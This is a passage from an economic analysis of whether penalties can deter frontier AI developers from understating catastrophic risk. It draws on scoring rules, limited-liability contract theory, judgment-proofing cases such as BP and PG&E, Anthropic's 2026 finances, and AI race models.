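Another common proper rule charges the forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The charge grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so a company with limited assets cannot always pay it. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) makes the same point, showing that a forecaster's budget determines which probabilities it can report without risking default. If the regulator set the scale so that a developer reporting 0.1 percent would owe its whole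 $10 billion after a catastrophe, one reporting 0.01 percent would owe $13.3 billion, more than it had. A developer that believed the risk was 0.1 percent would then do better by reporting zero.

Ordinary scoring rules also assume that the forecaster does not care what anyone does with the forecast. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, gives the example of a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or rent a banquet hall. A forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to predict rain. Boutilier shows that the mayor can still get an honest forecast by adding payments that offset the forecaster's interest in the decision. To offset a developer's interest, G, the regulator has to know G and the developer has to be able to pay. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) treats the conflict between scoring rules and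 a forecaster's interest in the decision as an established result.

Boutilier also finds that the incentive needs to be strong mainly near the point where the forecast would change the decision. That favors a rule with a threshold if the regulator only has to decide whether to allow a release. But his model assumes that everyone sees the outcome whatever the decision. If the regulator blocks the model, nobody learns whether it would have caused a catastrophe, so the forecast can't be scored.

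### The same limit in contract theory

Economists who study contracts have studied the same problem in cases where an employer or regulator deals with someone who knows more than it does. Danau and Vinella (2016), in *On the optimal use of correlated information in contractual design*, start from a 1988 result by Michael Riordan and David Sappington. If a public signal related to that person's private information arrives later, the employer or regulator can often get the truth at no extra cost by attaching a bet on the signal to each report. But this works only if the possible loss on the bet is no more than the informed person can lose.

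The state can use the catastrophe itself as the signal of whether a developer reported honestly. Suppose a developer that reports a 0.1 percent risk wins $2.2 billion from the state if there is no catastrophe and loses $2.2 trillion if there is one. A developer that believes the risk is 0.1 percent breaks even on average. One that believes it is 1 percent expects to lose $20 billion, just enough to cancel its gain from lying. The loss needed is the same $2.2 trillion as under the best scoring rule, because a year without a catastrophe is very weak evidence of which developer is telling the truth.

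A better signal greatly reduces the loss needed. Suppose that after the report, a high-risk model would fail an independent test 60 percent of the time and a low-risk model 10 percent of the time. The state could pay a developer that reported low risk $4 billion if its model passed and charge it $36 billion if it failed. A developer with a low-risk model would still break even on average, while one with a high-risk model would lose an average of $20 billion. However, the honest developer would have a one in ten chance of losing $36 billion, and it might refuse that risk even on fair terms.

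If the company cannot afford the bet, the state has to accept some dishonesty, demand less of the company or pay it for the truth. In *Limited Liability Contracts* (1983), Sappington studied an employer who hires a worker to produce goods. The worker learns how productive he is only after signing. If there is no limit on his losses, he can pay the employer a fixed sum and keep the value of everything he makes, so he always produces the efficient amount. If he can quit without a loss, the employer has to pay him extra when he is productive so that he does not pretend to be less productive. In an example with two equally likely levels of productivity, the employer reduces this extra payment by accepting output of 2/7 instead of the efficient 1/2 when the worker is less productive.

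A regulator could in principle also pay developers extra for honest reports of high risk. Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets could gain $20 billion by lying and had a 10 percent chance of being caught. Even if it would lose everything when caught, its expected penalty would be only $10 billion, so the regulator could pay it another $10 billion to report honestly. A legislature seems unlikely to agree to this, and the payment might also tempt developers with safe models to claim they were dangerous.

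Robert Innes showed in 1990 that when each side of a contract can lose only a limited amount, the contract that best encourages effort can resemble a loan. The person doing the work owes a fixed sum and keeps whatever is left when things go well. Because punishment is limited, the incentive has to come from the reward for good results. Such rewards don't help much with rare catastrophes. A $1 billion bonus for a year without a catastrophe would be worth only $9 million more to a developer with a 0.1 percent risk than to one with a 1 percent risk.

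A developer knows things about its risk that the regulator does not, and it also decides how hard to work on reducing that risk. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, study these two problems together and find that the best contract always mixes features from earlier studies of each one alone.

### The assumptions that matter most

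The most important omission is probably reputation. A developer caught lying may lose customers, employees and the trust of regulators, none of which a court can seize and sell. Suppose a court could collect $60 billion and exposure would destroy another $140 billion of value for the shareholders. With a detection probability of 0.1, the shareholders would expect to lose $20 billion by lying, which would be just enough to make honesty the better choice even though reachable assets were far below $200 billion. Adding the two losses can count the same money twice, though, because the price a court could get for the business already depends partly on its reputation.

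If a developer tells the same lie every three months and has a 5 percent chance of detection each time, the chance that the state catches it within five years is 64 percent. Repeated reporting therefore makes a long deception harder to sustain, although the gain from lying also grows over time. But if the penalty for the first lie would already take everything the developer has, the next lie adds nothing to it. Correcting the record could be ruinous too, unless the law gives a large discount to companies that come forward. Under Kaplow and Shavell's condition, a developer with $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of detection will confess only if confessing costs it no more than $10 billion.

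Reputation also matters less to a company that may not survive an honest report. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that for many AI companies, falling behind competitors is probably a more pressing threat to survival than rare catastrophic liability. If an honest report would destroy the company, its shareholders can keep some of their investment only by lying and not being caught by the state. No financial penalty on the company can make honesty the better choice for them unless detection is certain.

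The condition also assumes that the developer knows its own risk. A law that punishes only knowing falsehoods gives the developer a reason not to find out. A scoring rule can reward investigation, but the reward is again small when the stake is limited and the event is rare. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that testing would reveal a 1 percent risk and a 90 percent chance that it would reveal a 0.1 percent risk. With a $10 billion stake, the test would be worth only about $8 million to the developer under the best rule, by the formula of Li and colleagues, and about $73,000 under the squared-error rule.

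A risk-averse developer might report honestly with fewer assets than the condition requires, because it would give the possible penalty more weight than its average cost. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) derives scoring rules with bounded payments for risk-averse forecasters, but the right rule depends on how risk-averse the forecaster is. A regulator would have trouble measuring that for a large company, which is probably close to risk-neutral anyway.

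## What a court could collect from a frontier AI developer

If a developer would gain $20 billion by understating its risk and has a 10% chance of being caught, a fine can deter it only if a court could collect at least $200 billion. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, had far less than that in 2025, but by late November 2026 it had roughly $200 billion in cash. A court might still collect much less, depending on when it ruled, what had happened to the business by then and who else the company owed.

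### The size of the loss

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines whether frontier developers are judgment-proof. Its author, Cristian Trout of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tested each developer against a liability of $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because the largest property and liability policies cover a few billion dollars, and companies that combine several policies can get at most $20 billion in coverage. The figure is an estimate of what insurers could cover, not of how much damage an AI system might do.

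Trout thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, but that this would probably bankrupt smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere, leaving their victims with partial payment. Anthropic was a possible exception because it might be able to raise more money. OpenAI might too, but its investors could panic and try to sell. Trout considered Elon Musk's company xAI financially safer, partly because Musk was worth about $374 billion. That seems too generous, because under limited liability a court could not take Musk's own money for xAI's debts. His wealth would help the victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

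Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, concluded instead that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and proposed making the other developers cover the shortfall. Friedman compared such a catastrophe to the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and to Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage.

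Friedman and Trout disagree mainly because they assume different losses. A pandemic on Friedman's scale would cost 800 times as much as the loss in Trout's test, so Alphabet could easily pass the test and still be unable to pay for the pandemic. They conflict only over losses in between, such as damage on the scale of Katrina. Friedman doubted that any AI firm could cover that much, but Alphabet probably could, since it ended 2025 with more than $400 billion in net assets. The legal definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion of property damage and has no upper limit, so it covers losses ranging from what any large developer could pay to more than all of them could pay together.

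Trout also doubts that wealth makes much difference to how developers behave. Trout suggests that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not act differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, because the race for market share matters more to them. That may be right, but the thought experiment is weak evidence about fines. Cash affects a company's incentives only if someone has a realistic chance of taking it, and a state that can fine a developer $1 million has little chance of taking $80 billion.

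### Cash, net assets and market value

A company's wealth can mean its cash, its net assets or its market value. Cash, including investments the company can sell quickly, is the easiest for a court to collect. Net assets are everything the company owns minus everything it owes, as valued in its accounts. Market value is the total price of its shares. Trout used figures from the first half of 2025, and the market values have risen substantially since then.

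| Developer | Value in Trout's article | Later value | Cash held or raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $60 billion | $1.75 trillion (November 2026) | $122 billion held before its share sale, plus about $80 billion from the sale |
| OpenAI | $300 billion | $852 billion (March 2026) | $122 billion raised in March 2026 |
| xAI | $80 billion | Part of SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion (June 2026) | No separate figure |

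Anthropic's finances became public in October 2026, when it filed its prospectus for a public share sale. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, put its cash and short-term investments at $122 billion, while the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The sale on November 19 raised about $81 billion more, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders were offering only about 3 percent of the shares for sale, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier. Anthropic would now have ten times what it needs to pass Trout's test.

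Anthropic's accounts also show how misleading net assets can be. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, although the business brought in $3.9 billion in cash. Most of the loss, $72.4 billion, came from notes that investors can convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and the company recorded the increase as a cost. This reduced net assets but took no money out of the company, and the debt disappears once the notes become shares.

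OpenAI's position is less clear. NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public* (2026) gave its March valuation as $852 billion, and Your AI Reference (2026) put the money raised in that round at $122 billion. Neither figure shows how much money OpenAI had left by the end of the year. Investors may pay for a large round in stages, and OpenAI has been spending heavily. Trout cites 2024 projections that it would lose as much as $14 billion in 2026.

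The older technology companies have more assets to sell. According to their accounts for the end of 2025, Microsoft had nearly $400 billion in net assets and Meta more than $200 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each held between $80 billion and $130 billion in cash and securities. They also own data centres and earn large profits from businesses that don't depend on selling AI models, so they could borrow to pay a judgment much larger than their cash.

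Anthropic has promised much of its money to others. Tully found seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion, of which the company cannot cancel 70 percent, or $441 billion, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Mowshowitz put its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. These payments fall due over years, and the company expects to make them from revenue as well as savings. But by the time a court issues a judgment in 2029, the company may have spent much of the $200 billion on training models that are already out of date.

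The contracts would also reduce what the injured received in a bankruptcy. Suppose Anthropic still had $200 billion when it caused $400 billion of harm. If the injured were its only creditors, they would receive 50 cents on the dollar. If computing suppliers also claimed $441 billion as ordinary creditors, the injured would receive about $95 billion, or 24 cents on the dollar. Suppliers that could rent the capacity to someone else would have smaller claims, although they might struggle to find customers just after an AI disaster. Anthropic has also promised to cover some other parties' losses without an upper limit. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) calls these promises uncapped indemnities, and they could add more creditors.

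### Why market value overstates what a court could collect

Anthropic's cash is about 11 percent of its $1.75 trillion market value. Most of the rest depends on profits that investors expect. Tully reports that the company made $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, before accounting for employees' shares and several other items. At that rate, its market value is about 540 times its annual profit. A court cannot seize profits that the company has not yet earned. It can let creditors take over the business or sell it, but they will get only what the business is worth after the event that led to the judgment.

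A catastrophe would damage most of what makes an AI developer valuable:

- Staff can leave. Trout notes that California does not enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor. When OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman in 2023, more than 700 employees threatened to go to Microsoft.
- Customers can leave too. According to Nolan, five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Nearly half of its revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it.
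- The models would be hard to sell. Few companies would pay much for a model that had just caused a disaster, and the government might not let a bankruptcy trustee sell it to the highest bidder.
- There may be little equipment. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings, machines and other long-lived assets in the first half of 2026, because it rents most of its computing capacity.

The natural buyers for the rest would be other AI developers, and the same disaster would probably lower their share prices and make lenders wary of them.

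Share prices are volatile even without a disaster. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. Fortune reported in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026) that the price fell below $83 within a week and was about 45 percent above $83 by December 4. The company's market value therefore moved by at least $670 billion in about two weeks, more than three times its cash.

Market value is a better guide to what a court could collect if the lie comes out before anyone is hurt. Suppose an employee proves that Anthropic published a false risk report, and the company's market value halves to $875 billion. It would still have customers, staff and a product to sell, so it could probably raise several hundred billion dollars by issuing new shares. Existing shareholders would bear the cost because they would own a smaller part of the company. After a catastrophe, the company might be unable to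 raise any money.

A developer's reachable assets therefore depend on how the state discovers the lie. If there is a 5 percent chance that an employee exposes it and the developer is then fined $500 billion, the expected penalty is $25 billion, enough to outweigh a $20 billion gain from lying, though no current law allows a fine anywhere near that large. If there is also a 1 percent chance that a catastrophe exposes the lie, and the court can then collect $50 billion for it, that adds only $0.5 billion to the expected penalty.

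### How much insurers would pay

Trout expects existing insurance policies to cover most of the small accidents seen so far. Professional liability (errors and omissions) insurance might pay if a negligently built agent gave wrong information or put a bug in a customer's software. General liability insurance might pay if a product containing the agent injured someone, and some cyber policies might pay if the agent created a security hole. Few of these policies mention AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

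Trout considers it almost certain that existing insurance policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. These exclusions cover several of the disasters that risk reports are supposed to assess. Policies also limit the payment for each underlying mistake. If the limit is $5 million and one data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

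Insurers have become more cautious since Trout's article. In September, Rosanes (2026) found in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI and the market had no clear standard. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that AI exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies. Both articles mainly concern businesses that use AI, but developers seem likely to face at least as much caution, since a fault in one model can hurt many customers at once.

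The known insurance coverage is small. Insurance Journal (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though another person told the newspaper that the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is only 1.5 percent of the liability in Trout's test. OpenAI was considering setting aside investors' money to cover lawsuits itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and Sellers reports that its insurance did not cover the full amount.

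Anthropic's prospectus warns that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, according to the filing, even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Companies have legal reasons to list every possible danger in a prospectus, but the numbers support this warning. Trout puts the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers, the money they hold beyond what they owe, at about $1.1 trillion. A loss as large as the pandemic's would be more than 14 times that surplus.

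Insurance would rarely pay a fine for a deliberate lie. California law, for example, does not let an insurer cover a loss that the policyholder caused wilfully. This helps deterrence, since the developer has to pay the fine with its own money, but it also means that insurance does not raise the largest fine the developer can pay.

### What BP and PG&E paid

The oil company BP has probably paid more for a single industrial disaster than any other firm. In April 2010 one of its wells in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, killing 11 workers and causing a huge oil spill. BP estimated in 2018 that the disaster would cost it about $65 billion, including the clean-up, compensation and penalties. At the end of 2009 it had only about $8 billion in cash but about $100 billion in net assets.

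BP could pay because it had valuable assets to sell and years to pay. It suspended its dividend for three quarters and sold about $38 billion of assets. Its $20.8 billion settlement with the federal government and five Gulf states let it spread some payments over up to 18 years. Other oil companies were willing to buy its fields because the blowout had not reduced the value of the oil in them.

BP also understated the size of the leak while it was happening. It told investors that about 5,000 barrels of oil a day were leaking, but government scientists later estimated more than 50,000. In 2012, as part of a wider criminal settlement, BP pleaded guilty to obstructing Congress over the size of the leak. It also agreed to pay the US Securities and Exchange Commission a civil penalty of $525 million for misleading investors. That penalty was less than 1 percent of what the disaster cost the company.

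PG&E, which supplies electricity and gas in northern and central California, sought bankruptcy protection in January 2019, expecting more than $30 billion of claims from several large wildfires that its equipment had started. One of them, the Camp Fire of 2018, killed 85 people. The company settled the claims for $25.5 billion, of which $13.5 billion was to go to individual victims, $11 billion to insurers and others holding insurers' claims, and $1 billion to local governments.

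Half of the $13.5 billion for victims of PG&E's fires came as PG&E shares, so their compensation depended on the company's share price. The trust that paid them eventually covered about 70 percent of the value of their approved claims. The shares were worth something because PG&E's business survived. Its customers could not easily buy electricity elsewhere, and state regulators set its prices to cover its approved costs and a profit.

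BP and PG&E each paid more than the $20 billion in Trout's test, but far less than a pandemic-scale disaster would cost. Anthropic has far more cash than either company had, so it could pay either bill quickly if the judgment came soon. It would find it harder to pay in instalments or shares, as they did, because its customers can switch to another developer within days.

### How a company can put assets out of reach

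*Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2005; RAND Journal of Economics, 2008), by Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier, studies companies that borrow to leave less for accident victims. Its main example is the New York taxi business. Taxi and livery accidents in the city rose by 41 percent in the 1990s, and many victims could not collect what the courts had awarded them. Owners had borrowed against their taxi licences, worth about $275,000 each, so lenders had first claim on the licences. Some owners had also divided large fleets into companies that held only two or three licences each. One permanently disabled man was awarded $3.2 million by a jury and settled for $132,000.

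Che and Spier illustrate the incentive with smaller numbers. An entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a taxi licence and will earn another $200 from the business. There is a one in ten chance of an accident that does $1,000 of harm. A lender with first claim on the licence takes no risk and charges no interest, and victims can collect only the $200. If victims have first claim, they can collect the full $500, so the lender demands a repayment of $333 to make up for the risk. The entrepreneur expects to make $180 in the first case and $150 in the second, and the $30 difference comes entirely from the victims.

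Up to a point, giving the lender first claim makes the entrepreneur more careful. Suppose $18 worth of effort would reduce the chance of an accident from 20 percent to 10 percent. An entrepreneur who owes $300 would lose $200 in an accident, so the effort saves $20 on average and is worth it. One who owes $333 would lose only $167, so the effort saves $16.70 on average and isn't worth it.

The danger comes from borrowing more than the business needs. The entrepreneur can also borrow $200 against the future income and spend it. An accident then costs the entrepreneur nothing, so the entrepreneur has no reason to take care. In Che and Spier's model, even a company that could have paid for the worst possible accident may borrow so much that it can no longer pay. Che and Spier propose giving lenders first claim only up to a fixed limit and ranking any further loans behind the victims' claims.

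A company that borrows money puts it out of victims' reach only by paying it out to shareholders, usually through dividends or share buybacks. Until then, victims can still collect the borrowed cash. Once the money belongs to shareholders, limited liability protects it. A bankruptcy trustee can sometimes recover payments that a company made while it was insolvent, but usually only those from the last two to four years. This rule therefore poses little risk to a healthy company that pays out its profits long before a disaster.

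AI start-ups don't seem to be paying large profits to their owners now. They are raising money and spending it on growth, and Mowshowitz concludes from the Anthropic prospectus that shareholders should expect no dividends. The risk that a court could collect too little would be greater if growth slowed and a developer began to pay out large profits. A false report that had helped earn those profits might be discovered only after they had been paid out.

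Leasing also keeps equipment out of reach of the people a developer injures. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a newsletter from the share marketplace Augment, describes a reported deal worth about $36 billion in which a separate company would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the chips would belong to the leasing company and its lenders, so injured people couldn't collect them. Anthropic probably wants the lease because it is a cheaper way to finance the chips. Leasing also lets Anthropic keep the cash it would have spent on buying them, but that cash gradually goes on rent, and Anthropic owns no chips when the lease ends.

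A company can also move dangerous work into a subsidiary or hand it to a small supplier. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for signs that American companies had done this with work that exposed employees to serious diseases. These diseases can take decades to appear, so a small company has time to pay out its profits and close before anyone sues. Large companies had more reason to move such work out after courts expanded liability in the early 1970s.

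Ringleb and Wiggins examined whether more small corporations entered the riskier industries after liability increased. They found that the number of small corporations rose by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980, which they attributed to large firms avoiding liability. The evidence is indirect, because they counted companies and did not track whether particular tasks moved from one company to another. Greater liability can also attract new firms by changing costs and prices, even if every firm can pay its damages.

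Later evidence is mixed. Che and Spier cite a 2002 study by Richard Brooks, which found that oil companies brought more operations in-house after liability for spills increased, perhaps to control safety more closely. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across American states with different liability laws and found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe overall. Small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Companies probably move some risk to firms that cannot pay, although the 20 percent figure may overstate how often they create new firms to do so.

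Training a frontier model costs too much for a company with few assets, unless a richer parent pays. Such a company could more easily run a finished model. A developer could license its model to a small subsidiary that sells agents to hospitals or power companies, and keep its cash in the parent company. SpaceX may already have some protection of this kind. If xAI is a separate company within the group, people harmed by its models could not collect from the rocket business unless a court made the parent pay. California's SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies when it decides which developers are large, so a developer could not escape the reporting rules just by splitting itself up, but the law does not make affiliates pay one another's damages.

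## What a developer gains by understating risk in a race

Nobody has measured what a developer gains by understating the risk of its models, because the gain depends on what would have happened if the developer had reported honestly. For a developer the size of Anthropic, rough estimates range from under $1 billion to about $60 billion, and even the lowest is hundreds of times California's maximum fine.

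### Where the gain comes from

An understated report can let a developer release a model earlier, spend less on safety, raise money on better terms and improve its chance of leading the market for years. Friedman thinks the first company to sell a highly capable general-purpose model could win a disproportionate market share and easier access to capital. Investors seem to expect large rewards too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that in 2025 they valued Anthropic at about 30 times its last annual revenue, OpenAI at 75 times and xAI at 800 times.

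The money saved on safety is probably a small part of what a developer gains by understating risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. If 150 such people each cost $5 million a year, which is a guess, the move takes $750 million of work a year away from new models.

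The effect on fundraising could be larger. If a worrying risk report had lowered the price in Anthropic's November share sale by 5 percent (also a guess), Anthropic would have raised about $4 billion less from the same shares.

### The price of a delay

Time is probably worth more than either. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a law that would make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

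The developer could still sell the model during the wait, so most of its loss would come from delays to later models. Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they assume the wait applies to every improvement from January 2027 onward.

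If a delay cost a $1.75 trillion company 1 percent of its value, it would lose $17.5 billion, or 17,500 times a $1 million fine. The table compares this hypothetical loss with other estimates of what a 90-day delay would cost Anthropic. The last column gives the detection probability at which a $200 billion penalty, roughly the company's cash, would cancel the gain.

| Assumption about a 90-day delay | Loss | Multiple of a $1 million fine | Detection probability needed |
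|---|---|---|---|
| It loses 10 percent of one quarter's revenue, half of which would have been profit | $0.84 billion | 840 | 0.4% |
| It lowers the company's value by 1 percent | $17.5 billion | 17,500 | 9% |
| All future profits arrive 90 days late | $36 billion | 36,000 | 18% |
| It adds 5 percentage points to the chance of losing half the company's value for good | $44 billion | 44,000 | 22% |

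The first row uses the third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz reports. The third row starts with the $1.55 trillion of market value that isn't cash and discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. If profits arrived five months late, as in Lifland's upper estimate for white-collar work, the loss would be about $60 billion. The revenue and market value are real figures, but the discount rate and all the other assumptions in the table are guesses.

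Some evidence suggests that investors care about small differences between models. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to a period when its models compared poorly with its rivals', and notes that the company's valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4 percent on the news. At the November market value, that would be $70 billion. The price already reflected some of the bad news, and seasonal effects may also have hurt sales.

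Investors have also welcomed a delay. On November 30 Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The company gained more than $100 billion in value, whereas the table implies a loss. But Amodei published the proposals for slowing the whole industry on the same day, and rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The delay may also have been smaller than it sounded, since research continued. By Lifland's model, it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly too low.

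When every developer must wait, each loses less than it would by waiting alone, because nobody falls behind. But a shared wait also creates a new reason to lie. A developer that reported its new model as only slightly better than the last could start using it for research at once, 60 to 90 days before an honest rival with an equally strong model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial because American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart". A 90-day head start could therefore change which company leads.

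### Why shareholders favour gambles

Because of limited liability, shareholders keep all the gains from a gamble but bear only part of the losses. Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion and will keep that value if it reports honestly. If it understates the risk and releases a model early, it gains $30 billion, but there is a one in ten chance of a catastrophe that does $500 billion of harm.

| | No catastrophe (90%) | Catastrophe (10%) | Average |
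|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Understated report, with limited liability | $80 billion | $0 | $72 billion |
| Understated report, if shareholders had to pay for all the harm | $80 billion | –$420 billion | $30 billion |

Shareholders who had to pay for all the harm would want an honest report. With limited liability, they gain an average of $22 billion by lying, while victims bear an average of $42 billion in uncompensated losses.

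The temptation to understate risk is greater in a company that is close to failing, because its shareholders have little left to lose. If an honest report would leave the shares worth $1 billion in total, and lying would give a one in ten chance that they are worth $20 billion and otherwise nothing, then lying is worth $2 billion to shareholders on average, even though it would wipe them out 90 percent of the time.

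The example leaves out some reasons for shareholders to be careful. An investor who owns shares in hundreds of companies would lose money on the others if a catastrophe damaged the whole economy. Shareholders could also die in the catastrophe, and limited liability would not protect them from that.

Shareholders also don't always control a developer's decisions. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has a legal duty to balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. These arrangements should weaken the pressure to gamble, but they don't remove it, because the company still needs investors and pays many employees partly in shares.

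### A race with one winner

The best-known model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1, and more precaution slows it down. The team with the highest ability minus precaution wins, and its level of precaution is the probability that its AI is safe. If the AI is unsafe, every team gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

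Suppose e is 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster, and both teams know that the leader is 0.2 ahead in ability. The trailing team will cut its precautions as far as it must to win. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its precautions to 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the trailing team would rather lose to a safe winner than win with very few precautions, so the leader can take precautions of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. In general, a leader that is ahead by Δ takes precautions of Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1.

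Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. They also found that the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's abilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions further than one that can only guess.

In the model, each team chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the others do. The model also assumes that the winner takes everything that matters, which seems too strong for companies that now share a growing market.

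### When rivals can respond

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change how fast they develop their capabilities at any time. Each company's profit rises with its own capabilities and falls with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the companies can go. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits forever. The companies care only about profit, so they ignore any harm to other people.

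If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, both slow down without any law or agreement, because each knows that a disaster would destroy its own business. Between these levels, either outcome can be stable, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

Suppose racing would increase both companies' profits by 10 percent a year, keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 5 percent, and racing carries a constant yearly risk of disaster. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both companies earn more by slowing down once that risk exceeds about 5 percent. At 1 percent they would race, however many people a disaster would kill. So even if both reported a 1 percent risk honestly, they would have no commercial reason to slow down, and a regulator would have to make them.

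*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies companies that cannot restart once they stop. In one example, companies compete for shares of a prize that grows as their technology improves. If the shares were fixed, the companies would stop when the rate of disaster reached 0.3 per unit of time. Competition for shares can keep them going until the rate reaches 0.8.

### What happens when rivals also misreport

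In the 2016 model, a trailing team can gain by hiding how good it is. Suppose again that e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, but the trailing team falsely convinces the leader that the gap is 0.5. The leader then takes precautions of 0.5. The trailing team can win with precautions just under 0.3, so its expected payoff rises from zero to almost 0.3. Once leaders expect such lies, they will ignore reassuring reports, including honest ones.

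Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. If companies can hide their internal models for a time, each can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a slow pace harder for them to maintain. A false risk report can hide a model in the same way. *Racing to Ruin* adds a delay before a company learns that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, it is possible that neither company ever stops, which makes disaster certain. This outcome is also possible if each company has too little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop.

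The two approaches reach different conclusions about openness. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that knowing how close a rival is makes a team more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, seeing a rival slow down usually makes it safer to slow down too, although with moderate trust, faster news can tempt each company to wait for the other to stop first. Their assumptions seem closer to the present industry, since developers release models every few months and can respond to each other. But for honest reports to reassure rivals, developers would need to see each other's reports. California's confidential summaries of internal models go to the state, so they can't reassure a rival unless the state shares some of the information.

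Misreporting probably also spreads because a developer has the most to gain from lying when it thinks its rivals are lying and moving ahead. This holds if, as *Racing to Ruin* assumes, further progress raises a company's profits by at least as large a percentage when its rival is more advanced as when it is less advanced. A penalty that keeps one developer honest would then also reduce the others' temptation to lie.

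*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development that was faster and better paid. Fear of falling behind and the other player's choices helped drive unsafe development, so appetite for risk alone could not explain it. Executives may behave differently from people playing a game, but they probably watch their rivals at least as closely.

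### Evidence that caution can pay

Amodei argues that competition can reward safety as well as punish it. He says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, he says, and something similar sometimes happens with customers. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, but the one about recruits is plausible because developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

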